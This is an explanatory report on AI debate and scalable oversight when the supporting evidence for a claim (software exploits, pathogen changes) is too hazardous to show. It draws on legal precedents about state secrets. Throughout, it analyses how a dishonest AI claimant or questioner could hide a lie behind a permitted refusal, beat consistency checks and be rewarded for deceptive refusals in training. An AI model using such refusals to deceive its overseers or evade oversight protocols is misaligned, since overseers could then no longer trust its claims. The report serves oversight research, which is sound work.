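# Verifying AI claims when the evidence is too dangerous to show

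## What is being checked, and why can the evidence not be shown?

AI oversight means deciding whether to rely on what an AI system produces. This gets harder as systems become more capable, because a person who could not have found an answer often cannot tell a good one from a plausible one. Researchers call methods that try to solve this problem scalable oversight, and many of them rely on questioning. A person or a second AI system asks for the reasons behind a claim, then for the reasons behind those reasons, until they reach something simple enough to check. This assumes that every question gets an answer, but for some claims an honest answer would help a reader do serious harm, so the model ought to refuse to give it.

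### Two claims with unprintable proofs

If an AI model claims to have found a way into a named, widely used program, publishing the claim gives an attacker very little. Proving it means producing a working attack, which anyone who obtains it can use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) faced this problem thousands of times in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They tested a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, and reported that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so the team described several only in the abstract and conceded that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". Most outsiders could not rerun the test either. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the model to roughly 50 organisations,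 including Microsoft, Apple and other vendors of critical infrastructure. Patching has been slow since then. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software). To the company's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them.

A model might claim that a certain change would make a pathogen spread more easily. That claim is fairly safe to publish if it doesn't name the change, but nobody should publish the proof, which includes what the change is, how to make it, and what happened when someone tried. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when two laboratories submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that the US National Science Advisory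 Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended printing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, the virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that scientific papers are meant to let others duplicate the findings, which nobody can do from a conclusion alone.

The board also asked the researchers to say more about how they had protected laboratory workers and the public. Those protections address the danger of performing an experiment, which exists regardless of what anyone later writes about it. This report is about a separate danger, that of people reading the evidence.

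### How questioning narrows a dispute

Debate is an oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can tell which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which each side gains exactly what the other loses. The paper's central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In one of their examples, Alice is the claimant (the system whose claim is under test), Bob is the questioner who challenges the claim, and the judge is the arbiter who rules on it. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Bob thinks the total is wrong, and the judge cannot count that far. So Alice must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is also wrong,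 and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. Twenty rounds reduce a range of a million numbers to a single number. Apart from some addition, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

Alice can win a debate of two statements if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) holds, where q is the question and H is the judge's rule. This means she has some statement x that the judge accepts against every reply y from Bob. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play and a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks one side's answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions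 are quick to verify once supplied. Real models and people do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy.

Arguments in ordinary language are more slippery than prime counts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, described debates that they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019, mostly on physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could survive by shifting the meaning of a phrase. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside, "the iceberg" meant ice and air together when that helped the argument and the ice alone when it did not. Their remedy was cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot confer. The questioner puts a query to a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the disputed statement, so the copy knows nothing of the attack that came later. If the copies all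 give one meaning, the questioner goes straight to the step which that meaning makes false. If they give different meanings, the questioner shows the arbiter the contradiction. (Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team wrote rules to approximate the effect.)

Later theorists also use "debate" for a related procedure, in which the claimant writes out every step of a computation and the questioner points to one error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation of s elementary operations, the arbiter can rule after reading log₂ s + 3 bits: log₂ s bits to identify the disputed operation, one for the claimant's result, and two for the operation's inputs. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) sets out a version for computations that involve chance. The claimant states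 the probability of each next bit, the questioner either accepts it or stops the debate, and the arbiter rules only on the disputed probability.

Having the arbiter read so little helps less than one might expect when the claim is hazardous. The arbiter reads 23 bits, but the claimant has written out all million operations and the questioner has had to search them for the error. The questioner also chooses which part the arbiter reads, and in a dispute over whether an attack on a program works, the best choice is the step on which the attack depends. Irving and colleagues made the general point with a coin toss, saying that two systems cannot usefully debate heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed".

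Experiments with recent models support the same conclusion. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic puzzles. In one condition the judge heard only the system that had produced the answer; in another it also heard an independent critic. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, by 14 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Typically, when the critic helped, it supplied a small counterexample, and the judge worked through it and reversed its verdict. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise its objections without testing them. The evidence is limited to five pairings and to puzzles whose answers a program could check.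 Still, the result is directly relevant to hazardous claims, because the judge has nothing to test when a claimant withholds the decisive step.

### Weak arbiters and absent ones

An arbiter is weak when it could not have done the claimant's work and cannot follow all of it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for this in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied a small-scale version of the problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker language models in place of human judges to assess stronger ones. When a claim is hazardous, an arbiter may also be weak because it is not allowed to see the evidence, even if it has the skill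 to judge it. These studies do not cover that kind of weakness.

Sometimes there is no arbiter and a fixed rule decides. Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as their model: two strong programs play on from a disputed position, and even a novice can apply the rules to see who won. Most subjects have no such scoring, and the usual substitute is consistency. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes asking a model questions whose true answers must have a known relation. For example, an event cannot be less likely to happen by 2030 than by 2028. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, a method from crowdsourcing that rewards an answer for helping to predict what other respondents answer. The intuition is that truthful and informative answers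 do this best. Both rules judge how well answers fit together, so a false story can score well if it is told consistently.

### Ability, correctness and danger

The claims "I can do this", "this result is correct" and "this is how dangerous it is" are easy to confuse, but they need different checks.

A claim of ability is about what a system can do in general, and testers check it by watching the system perform. Developers want this check before they release a model. Shah and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a score threshold above which the developer treats misuse as possible. Developers typically use them to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability and so needs no special safeguards. One success shows that the model has the ability, but a long run of failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. A regulator might want someone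 with no stake in the release to run the same test.

A claim of correctness concerns a single output, such as a claim that a particular flaw exists or that a change has a particular effect. The software maintainer has the most at stake, since a false report wastes time and a true one means the software needs a patch. Of the 37,966 candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94.2%. Another AI system can also check such claims. Carlini and colleagues gave bug reports to a further agent running the same model and asked it to confirm that each was real and interesting. A correct output is only weak evidence of a model's ability. The team found one 27-year-old flaw during a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, although the successful run cost under $50. Anyone shown only that run would have badly overestimated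 the model's reliability.

Checking a result can also reveal the secret, even if nobody asks to read it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers a firm that wants evidence about a drug molecule designed by an AI system. An independent laboratory test needs a physical sample, and anyone who holds the sample can analyse it and recover the structure. The paper is concerned with protecting a trade secret, but the difficulty would be at least as great if the structure were hazardous.

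A claim about danger is the hardest of the three to settle, because it depends on facts outside the model: who might use the finding, what else they would need, and which defences stand in the way. Carlini and colleagues asked expert contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The team wrote that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims about thousands of severe flaws rested on those 198 reviews. How the reports were selected is a bigger problem than how few there were, because Anthropic's procedure was to send the highest-severity findings to human reviewers, so the 198 were probably not representative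 of the rest.

Full access to the evidence does not settle the question of danger either. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* recounts that the NSABB considered the bird flu papers twice. In late 2011 it wanted both redacted. In March 2012 it unanimously recommended publishing one revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other (NSABB 2012). Changes to the manuscripts account for some of the reversal, but eighteen people who could read that other revised paper still disagreed about it. A regulator who has to approve a release needs an answer to this question more than to the other two, but this answer is the most likely to be disputed.

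### Degrees of hazardous detail

Hazardous detail is information that would help someone cause serious harm if disclosed. How much it would help depends on how specific it is and who reads it. Naming a topic, such as flaws in web browsers, reveals almost nothing. A skilled reader can learn from a general method where to start looking, but would still have most of the work to do. Most of the danger comes from working recipes, which remove the need for skill. An expert can work out from a hint what a beginner would need in full. Even a claim without any details reveals some information, because others learn from it that a search would succeed.

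People who handle such material already disclose parts of it. The NSABB recommended publishing conclusions but withholding methods. Carlini and colleagues described one unpatched flaw by the type of software and the general type of error, and withheld the product's name. Anthropic's dashboard releases each finding in stages. It shows only a date and a digital fingerprint of the report until the maintainer has been told of the flaw. It adds severity ratings once the report has been sent, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. A claimant therefore seldom has to refuse to discuss a whole subject, and can often answer some questions before reaching a detail that must be withheld.

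Researchers and institutions can respond to that withheld step in five broad ways. They can avoid asking about dangerous subjects, or let a trusted checker see the step and report only a verdict. They can publish a fingerprint of the evidence now and the evidence itself once it is harmless. They can also use a cryptographic proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Finally, they can ask a harmless substitute question and treat the answer as evidence about the hazardous one.

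## What goes wrong when a refusal to answer is allowed?

Cross-examination normally counts silence against the party that stays silent. When an opponent refuses to say what it means, Barnes and colleagues advised an honest debater to rephrase the question and, if the refusals continue, to show them to the judge as evidence of evasion. They also thought that a debater who won't commit to a point shouldn't be able to argue from it. This advice assumes that an honest system has no good reason to refuse. If the rules allow a refusal because the answer would contain hazardous detail, an honest system does have a good reason, and a dishonest system can refuse in the same words.

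### One disputed step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets out a protocol short enough to show where allowing a refusal does damage. The claimant and the questioner are both capable AI systems. The arbiter has little time but can put a few questions to human raters. All three know the question and the procedure for answering it, which may be instructions in plain English. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials lasting at least six weeks, and combine their results.

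The protocol has three steps:

1. The claimant follows the procedure and writes down everything it does, ending with its answer.
2. The questioner names one place in this transcript where it thinks the claimant went wrong, and lists the entries on which that place depends.
3. The arbiter reads those entries and redoes that one step. It accepts the claim if the step is right and rejects it if the step is wrong.

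Any party may also cross-examine copies of the debaters. This is easy with a language model, because deleting the earlier messages of the debate from its input has the same effect as making a fresh copy.

An honest claimant always wins, because every step of a true transcript passes the check. This property, that true claims pass, is called completeness. If the procedure does not lead to the claimed answer, the transcript must contain a wrong step, and a questioner that runs the procedure itself will find it, so a lying claimant always loses to a competent questioner. This property is called soundness, which means that false claims are very unlikely to pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write c for the minimum chance that a true claim passes, and s for the maximum chance that a false one does, whatever the opponent tries. They require c to be above one half and s below it. In this protocol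 c is 1 and s is 0, and the number of human judgements needed does not grow with the length of the transcript.

A small sum shows how withholding a step disrupts this kind of check. Suppose the claimant says it has found four numbers that add up to 26. It lists 4, 7, 5 and 9, with running totals of 4, 11, 17 and 26. The questioner challenges the third total. The arbiter reads 11, 5 and 17, sees that 11 plus 5 is 16, and rejects the claim.

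Now suppose that the third number is hazardous, so the rules let the claimant withhold both it and the total beside it. The arbiter can't check the third total. It can't check the fourth either, because that depends on the third. An honest claimant whose third number was 6 would hand over exactly the same page as the liar whose third number was 5. (In a sum this short, a reader could work out that the number ought to be 6. Real withheld steps are seldom so easy to reconstruct, although the answers around them can give some of the content away.)

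Claims about software attacks and pathogens often have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle them with a variant in which the claimant first produces a proposed solution, called a witness, and then runs a procedure to check it. If someone claims to have found a way into a program, the witness is the attack itself. The hazardous detail is therefore present from the start, and the arbiter can't check any step that uses it directly.

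The protocol has no rule for a disputed step that the arbiter may not read, so someone has to add one. If the arbiter accepts such steps, a liar can make its one false step such a step and win every time, so s rises from 0 to 1. If the arbiter rejects them, the questioner can beat any honest claimant whose transcript contains a hazardous step by pointing to that step, without having found any error, so c falls from 1 to 0.

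Having the arbiter accept unreadable steps with some probability p does not help. The questioner can limit an honest claimant's chance of passing to p by pointing to the hazardous step, so c can't be higher than p. A liar whose only false step is a withheld one passes with a chance of at least p, so s can't be lower than p. The definition requires c > ½ > s, which no value of p allows. Computer scientists often strengthen a weak protocol by running it many times and taking the majority verdict, but that only works when c is already higher than s.

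The same paper's second protocol repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation, as in the example of counting primes. The debate can still end at a step that the arbiter is not allowed to read. The arbiter also has to read a full description of the computation's state in every round, so this protocol is likely to expose more hazardous detail than the first.

### When the questioner has to refuse

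In those examples the claimant holds the dangerous detail, but the questioner may hold it instead. If a claimant says that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, the claim is harmless, and the argument for it may be too, but the best refutation would be a description of such a flaw. Likewise, if a claimant says that no change of a certain type would make a pathogen spread more easily, the counterexample would be a change that does. Claims that something is safe often have dangerous refutations like these, and they are the claims a developer or regulator would most like to rely on.

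The protocol helps somewhat here, because the questioner only has to name a place in the transcript, which reveals little. This is enough if the arbiter can see the error once it knows where to look, but often it can't. A step such as "no input of this type gets past this check" looks correct until someone produces an input that does. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics typically changed a judge's mind by supplying a small counterexample, but a questioner whose objection is hazardous can't supply one.

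Barnes and colleagues had a related problem in their physics debates. Barnes argued both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. On the honest side, she was fairly sure the opposing argument was wrong, partly because its answer would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the faulty step. Under their rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. A questioner whose objection is too hazardous to share would lose under the same rule, even if it knew which step was faulty and why.

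The arbiter could let the questioner declare that it has seen a flaw it is not allowed to describe. If the arbiter ignores this declaration, false assurances of safety stand. But if the arbiter counts it as a successful objection, a dishonest questioner can defeat any true claim by pretending to have seen such a flaw. The claimant's refusal caused the same problem with the roles reversed.

The questioner's silence does even more harm once the systems are in ordinary use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have people judge the debates only during training. Afterwards the two systems still debate, but users trust the claimant's output unless the questioner stops the debate or points out a flaw. A questioner that stays silent to avoid disclosing information therefore lets a false claim through.

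The questioner could stop the debate without giving a reason, which would reveal very little. But it has to learn when stopping is justified from human raters' rulings on its objections during training, and the raters can't rule on objections they aren't allowed to read. The questioner would have to apply what it learned on harmless subjects to dangerous ones, and nobody could easily check that it had done so correctly.

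### What a refusal should cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues train both systems by having them debate each other for points. The designer of such a game could give refusals their own score and look for a value that favours honesty. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens.

Suppose a claimant scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and r for a refusal. The disputed step in an honest claimant's argument is hazardous 30% of the time, and the honest claimant refuses in those cases and wins the rest. A liar can always put its falsehood in a hazardous step, so it always refuses. The honest claimant averages 0.7 + 0.3r, and the liar gets r.

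| Score for a refusal (r) | Honest claimant's average | Liar's average | Honest claimant's gain from disclosing a hazardous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Setting r = −1 makes lying a bad strategy, but it also penalizes protecting the public. An honest claimant that reaches a hazardous step loses a point if it refuses and wins a point if it prints the detail, so a system trained on this score would learn to disclose.

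If a refusal scores r = 0, the honest claimant does better on average and has less to gain by disclosing. But a system with no true claim to make now risks nothing by lying, because it can then refuse and score 0, the same as if it had made no claim. If the questioner sometimes fails to challenge the false step, lying raises the system's average score. With r = +1, nobody has a reason to disclose and everybody wins, so the score doesn't distinguish honest claimants from liars.

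The trade-off remains at intermediate values of r. The honest claimant's lead over the liar is 0.7 × (1 − r), and its gain from disclosing a hazardous step is 1 − r. Because both are proportional to 1 − r, any change in r that makes lying less attractive also makes disclosure more attractive, in fixed proportion.

A separate penalty for disclosure removes this link. Suppose r = −1 and a claimant that prints hazardous detail loses 3 points. Disclosure then scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the −1 for refusing, so an honest claimant refuses. Its lead over the liar stays at 1.4 points. The penalty has to be larger if disclosures sometimes go unnoticed. If the arbiter catches only half of them, a penalty of 3 lowers the claimant's score by 1.5 on average, so disclosure averages −0.5 and is again better than refusing. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

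The 30% figure is also less stable than it looks in the table, because the questioner chooses which step to dispute. The questioner gains a point when the claimant loses one for refusing, so it benefits from finding and disputing a hazardous step whether or not that step contains an error. On claims with at least one such step, the share of disputes that end in refusal would climb towards 100%, and the honest claimant's average score would fall from 0.4 towards −1. The training would also reward the questioner for getting better at finding dangerous material, even though its job is to find errors.

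For some claims, every step that matters is hazardous. An honest claimant then always refuses to answer, as a liar does, and both receive r. Changing r doesn't separate them, and neither does penalizing disclosure, because neither claimant discloses anything. A good scoring rule can discourage lying or leaking secrets, but the arbiter sees the same refusal from both claimants here, so no rule based on what it sees can give them different scores.

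A refusal carries some information when honest claimants refuse less often than liars do. If half of all claimants lie, liars always refuse, and honest claimants refuse 30% of the time, about 77% of refusals come from liars, so an arbiter would be right to be suspicious of a refusal. As the honest refusal rate rises to 100%, that share falls to 50%, which is what the arbiter knew before it asked. To do better, it needs information from outside the exchange, such as an occasional audit by someone who is allowed to see the withheld steps.

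### When nobody can rule on the refusal

Even a weak arbiter can dismiss some refusals. A person with no special knowledge can see that a model protects no one by declining to say whether 11 and 5 make 16. Without an arbiter, the claimant decides which of its steps are hazardous, so a liar can hide a falsehood in a harmless step by calling that step dangerous. The problem then affects claims about ordinary subjects such as caffeine, as well as claims about pathogens.

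The penalty for disclosure also stops working. Someone has to notice when a claimant prints hazardous detail and deduct the points, but the only other party is the questioner, which gains whatever the claimant loses and would have a reason to report disclosures that never happened. Without a reliable penalty, the designer can only adjust r and again faces the trade-off in the table.

Refusals also defeat consistency checks, the usual substitute for an arbiter. Copies of a liar that all decline to answer can't contradict one another, so a rule that rewards agreement would give them the highest score. Limiting the number of refusals helps only a little, since a liar needs to withhold just one step if its conclusion depends on it. Designers could add a filter that reads each withheld answer and decides whether it is dangerous, but the filter would then be an arbiter with access to the secret,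 and they would need a reason to trust it.

### A secret accident report

Courts have much longer experience than AI researchers with evidence that one party may not show. They have to decide who bears the loss when the evidence stays hidden, and American law has settled this in two quite different ways.

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The crash killed six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers on board. The observers' widows sued the government, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows had asked for the Air Force's accident report and for statements by the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused, saying that the aircraft had been on a secret mission, but offered to let the survivors testify about anything that wasn't classified.

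The trial court ordered the government to produce the documents so that the judge could decide whether they were secret. When it refused, the court treated the government's negligence as proven. The widows won $225,000, according to *Herring v. United States*, a brief the U.S. Department of Justice filed in later litigation. In terms of the scoring example, the trial court had set r at −1 for the party that withheld the evidence.

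The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a judge must decide whether a claim of secrecy is appropriate, but "without forcing a disclosure of the very thing the privilege is designed to protect". The Court rejected automatically accepting every claim, because officials could abuse that, and it also rejected always requiring judges to read the evidence, because that would endanger the secret.

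Their compromise came from the law on self-incrimination, where a judge decides from the question and its setting whether an answer could be dangerous. If the circumstances show a reasonable danger that military secrets would come out, the judge should not read the document, even in private. The judge probes the claim of secrecy harder when the other side needs the evidence more. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need can override that claim.

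An arbiter could apply a similar test to an AI system by asking, without seeing the withheld step, whether an honest answer to the question could plausibly contain hazardous detail. This would expose a model that refuses on a harmless subject, but not one that hides a falsehood where hazardous detail would be plausible. The test is also easy to pass. In Reynolds, the justices knew that the aircraft carried secret equipment and inferred that the report might well mention it.

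The widows therefore had to prove negligence without the report. The justices thought this reasonable because the widows had not accepted the offer to question the survivors and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the crash. Back in the lower court, the widows settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award. Other courts have since disagreed about what should happen to a case when a claim of secrecy succeeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2012) notes that some have dismissed the whole case, while others have only removed the secret evidence and let the case continue.

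The ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953* says that the Air Force declassified the report in 1996 and that the report revealed little about the mission. It did reveal why the aircraft had crashed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court Rejects Fraud Claim in 1953 State Secrets Ruling* gives the cause as negligence by mechanics, the crew and the base commander. So the government had withheld the evidence the widows needed. In a petition quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004), the families said the papers contained "nothing approaching a 'military secret'" and accused the Air Force of lying.

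The families lost again in *Herring v. US* (2005), when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had not shown perjury and so could not support their claim of fraud. The reasoning, as the U.S. Department of Justice describes it in its brief, was that the Air Force's statement could be read as true because its claim of secrecy could cover the workings of the B-29 itself as well as the equipment on board. The government also argued that the report did reveal details of the mission, including the name of an electronics squadron and the altitude the aircraft had to fly at.

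The judges did not need to decide whether those details were sensitive, though they remarked that it would be nearly impossible to know which small facts might have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. The brief is one party's account of the dispute, and the ruling establishes only that the families failed to prove deliberate deceit, not that the refusal was justified. The two sides had the whole document and still disagreed about whether it would have been dangerous to publish in 1953.

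Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar, has criticised the original decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book on the case, the justices had at least two better options. They could have let the widows' award stand or had a judge read the report in private. The private reading would have helped more to show whether the secrecy was genuine, since letting the award stand would only have compensated the families.

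### When the government has to pay for its secrets

In criminal trials, the government usually bears the consequences of withholding evidence. The justices in Reynolds acknowledged earlier rulings that a prosecutor can keep evidence secret "only at the price of letting the defendant go free". The government chose to bring the case, so it would be unfair for it to withhold material that might help the defence. The justices did not apply this rule in Reynolds because the government was being sued.

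The U.S. Congress' *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980) requires a defendant who expects to reveal classified information at trial to first notify the court and the prosecution in writing. The judge then holds a hearing to decide which items the defence may use. The hearing is private if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets.

For any item the judge allows, the government may offer a substitute, either a summary of the secret or a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would.

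If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the information stays secret, but the judge must normally dismiss the charges. If dismissal would not serve the interests of justice, the judge can impose a milder penalty, such as dropping some of the charges, deciding the affected issue against the government, or striking out a witness's testimony. The government can appeal before any penalty takes effect, and it can still choose to allow disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Synopsis Of Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* describes one aim of the law as letting the government know in advance how a prosecution would harm national security. It also says that the hearings and substitutes exist so that courts can avoid imposing the penalties.

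A similar arrangement could work better than simply accepting or rejecting a withheld step. A claimant that has found a flaw in a program could describe the general type of error and what an attacker would gain, but leave out the attack. The arbiter would then decide whether a questioner with this summary had about as good a chance of exposing a mistake in the claim as one with the full evidence. If not, the claimant would have to disclose more or lose the point.

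The Act is also a useful model for handling a questioner that can't state its objection. A defendant may already know the secret that would help him, and the court can forbid him to reveal it. If it does, the judge must dismiss the charges or impose another penalty on the prosecution, rather than treat his silence as a lack of defence. By analogy, if the rules stop a questioner from describing a flaw, that should count against the claim. The comparison only holds if somebody has examined the objection first, as the judge does at the hearing. Otherwise a dishonest questioner could block any claim by hinting at a secret objection.

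The Act has a procedure for unforeseen questions that is similar to cross-examination by AI systems. If the defence asks a witness a question that might reveal classified information, the government can object before the witness answers. The judge can then require the government to describe what the witness would say, and the defence to describe what it hopes to learn. This lets the judge rule on a single refusal without the answer being heard in open court.

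The legal answer that suits an AI claim depends partly on who is asking for what. A developer that wants permission to release a model has chosen to claim that the model is safe, much as a prosecutor has chosen to bring charges. The reasoning of the criminal cases implies that a developer that withholds its evidence should not get permission. Under the rule in Reynolds, critics would have to prove that the model was dangerous without seeing evidence that only the developer held, and they would usually fail.

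### Where the comparison with courts fails

The criminal procedure depends on a judge who is allowed to read the secret and can compare the summary with the original to see what the government has left out. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, judges don't need a security clearance. For AI claims, there may be no arbiter, or the arbiter may not be allowed to see the hazardous detail or may not understand it. An arbiter who can't see or understand the detail can't tell an honest summary of a real attack from a well-written summary of one that doesn't exist. If the arbiter has to rely on the circumstances alone, it is in the same position as the justices in Reynolds.

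Courts also have a different purpose. A court can end a dispute by deciding who bears the loss, even if it never learns what happened. The settlement in Reynolds closed the original case in 1953, but the public did not learn the cause of the crash for more than forty years. Someone who checks an AI system's claim usually needs to know whether it is true. Even a rule that divides losses fairly can lead an arbiter to reject a true report of a flaw because the claimant withheld the proof. The flaw then stays in the program, where an attacker may find it. Such a rule can also lead to the approval of a dangerous model.

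People who claim secrecy in court take some risk. In Reynolds, the justices required the head of the department to make a formal claim after personally considering the matter, and officials who lie under oath can go to prison. An AI system faces no comparable risk. The nearest equivalent is its score in training, which can't distinguish honest refusals from dishonest ones when every important step is hazardous. The company that runs the system can face penalties, but it may not know whether a particular refusal was honest either.

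Training also repeats the same situation far more often than any court does. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in 1953 that American judges had limited experience with claims of military secrecy, whereas an AI system may play a debate game many thousands of times. If a certain kind of refusal wins points, training will tend to reinforce it, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

Finally, the accident report existed before anyone sued, so the families could obtain it decades later and compare it with what the Air Force had said. An AI system can refuse to show a step it never worked out, leaving no document to declassify.

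## Can dangerous subjects be left out of the questioning?

A dishonest AI can use a permitted refusal to conceal a lie, so designers may prefer to avoid questions it would have to refuse. They could list the dangerous subjects, run debates on everything else, and treat any claim about a listed subject as unproven. They can verify fewer claims as the list grows.

### Fields, claims, steps and details

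The broadest rule excludes a whole field, such as software security or the biology of pathogens. Nobody in the debate then has to handle hazardous detail, and questioning on other subjects can continue. But the arbiter can't test protective claims in that field, such as whether a patch fixes a security flaw or masks stop a virus, any more than it can test claims about breaking into a program or making a virus spread. Anthropic adopted something close to this rule when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology questions so that it could offer the model for other work. A less capable model answered the blocked questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

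A narrower rule would bar claims that an attack works or that a change makes a pathogen more dangerous, but allow claims about defence. The arbiter could check whether a patch fixes a known flaw, or whether an existing vaccine protects against a known strain. But it could not check claims about offensive ability, which a regulator deciding on a release needs most. It would also be less able to check reassuring claims, because refuting "this program has no exploitable flaw" means claiming that it has one.

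In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sort biology into three sets along similar lines. The most dangerous set covers topics such as obtaining high-risk pathogens, and they want models to refuse questions about these from all general users. The middle set covers research methods that could be misused, and vetted scientists could ask about these methods. The last set covers ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky topics, and they think models should always answer questions in this set.

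Designers can also let the claim into the debate and withhold only individual steps. A claimant that has broken into a program would say which version it tested, how often the attack succeeded and what an attacker would gain, but not how the attack works. For the pathogen, it would describe the animals, the controls and the statistics, but not the change. The questioner can then catch a careless claimant whose success rate doesn't fit its number of trials, but not a liar who gets the disclosed details right and puts the falsehood in the withheld step.

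The most fine-grained rule limits the detail of every answer. The claimant might name the type of programming error but not its location, or the stage of infection that a change affects but not the change itself. Every question still gets some answer, so the questioner can expose large contradictions but not small ones. In the earlier sum, the claimant gave a running total of 17 when the correct figure was 16. If it could only give totals to the nearest ten, both would round to 20 and the questioner would miss the error, but a false total of 47 would round to 50 and could still be caught.

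Limiting what each answer reveals also doesn't limit what the whole exchange reveals. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one line in a program of a million lines, by the same halving as in the prime-counting debate. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, warn of attackers who exploit this weakness by splitting a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. A designer would have to limit what all the answers reveal together.

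### What exclusion gains and what it costs

A ban on a whole field is easy to apply. Someone with no training in virology can see that a question is about viruses, and doesn't have to judge whether the answer would be dangerous. The ban also removes the reward for disclosure that caused the problem in the scoring example, because no score depends on a hazardous step if no debate touches one. If everyone treats an unchecked claim as unsupported and doesn't act on it, a liar gains nothing by making it.

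Some advocates of debate restrict its subjects for reasons other than danger. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched how debate might help make an AI research assistant safe. The assistant would answer only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. The institute leaves out questions that involve value judgements and keeps to areas where it expects human judges to have less systematic bias.

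One objection to exclusion is that mistakes in security and biology can do the most harm. Treating a claim as unsupported is cautious only when doing nothing is safe. If a developer says that its model can't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen and nobody can check this, a regulator can withhold approval. But if a model reports a flaw in a program, ignoring the report leaves the flaw in place. Suppose that leaving a real flaw open is 100 times as bad for a maintainer as investigating a report. The maintainer should then investigate any report with more than a 1% chance of being true. Outside firms confirmed the great majority of the Anthropic reports they reviewed, so even an unproven report from such a source easily exceeds that threshold. A supporter of exclusion can reply that the maintainer may investigate outside the debate. That is a good answer, but it means giving the hazardous detail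 to somebody trusted, so exclusion is not enough by itself.

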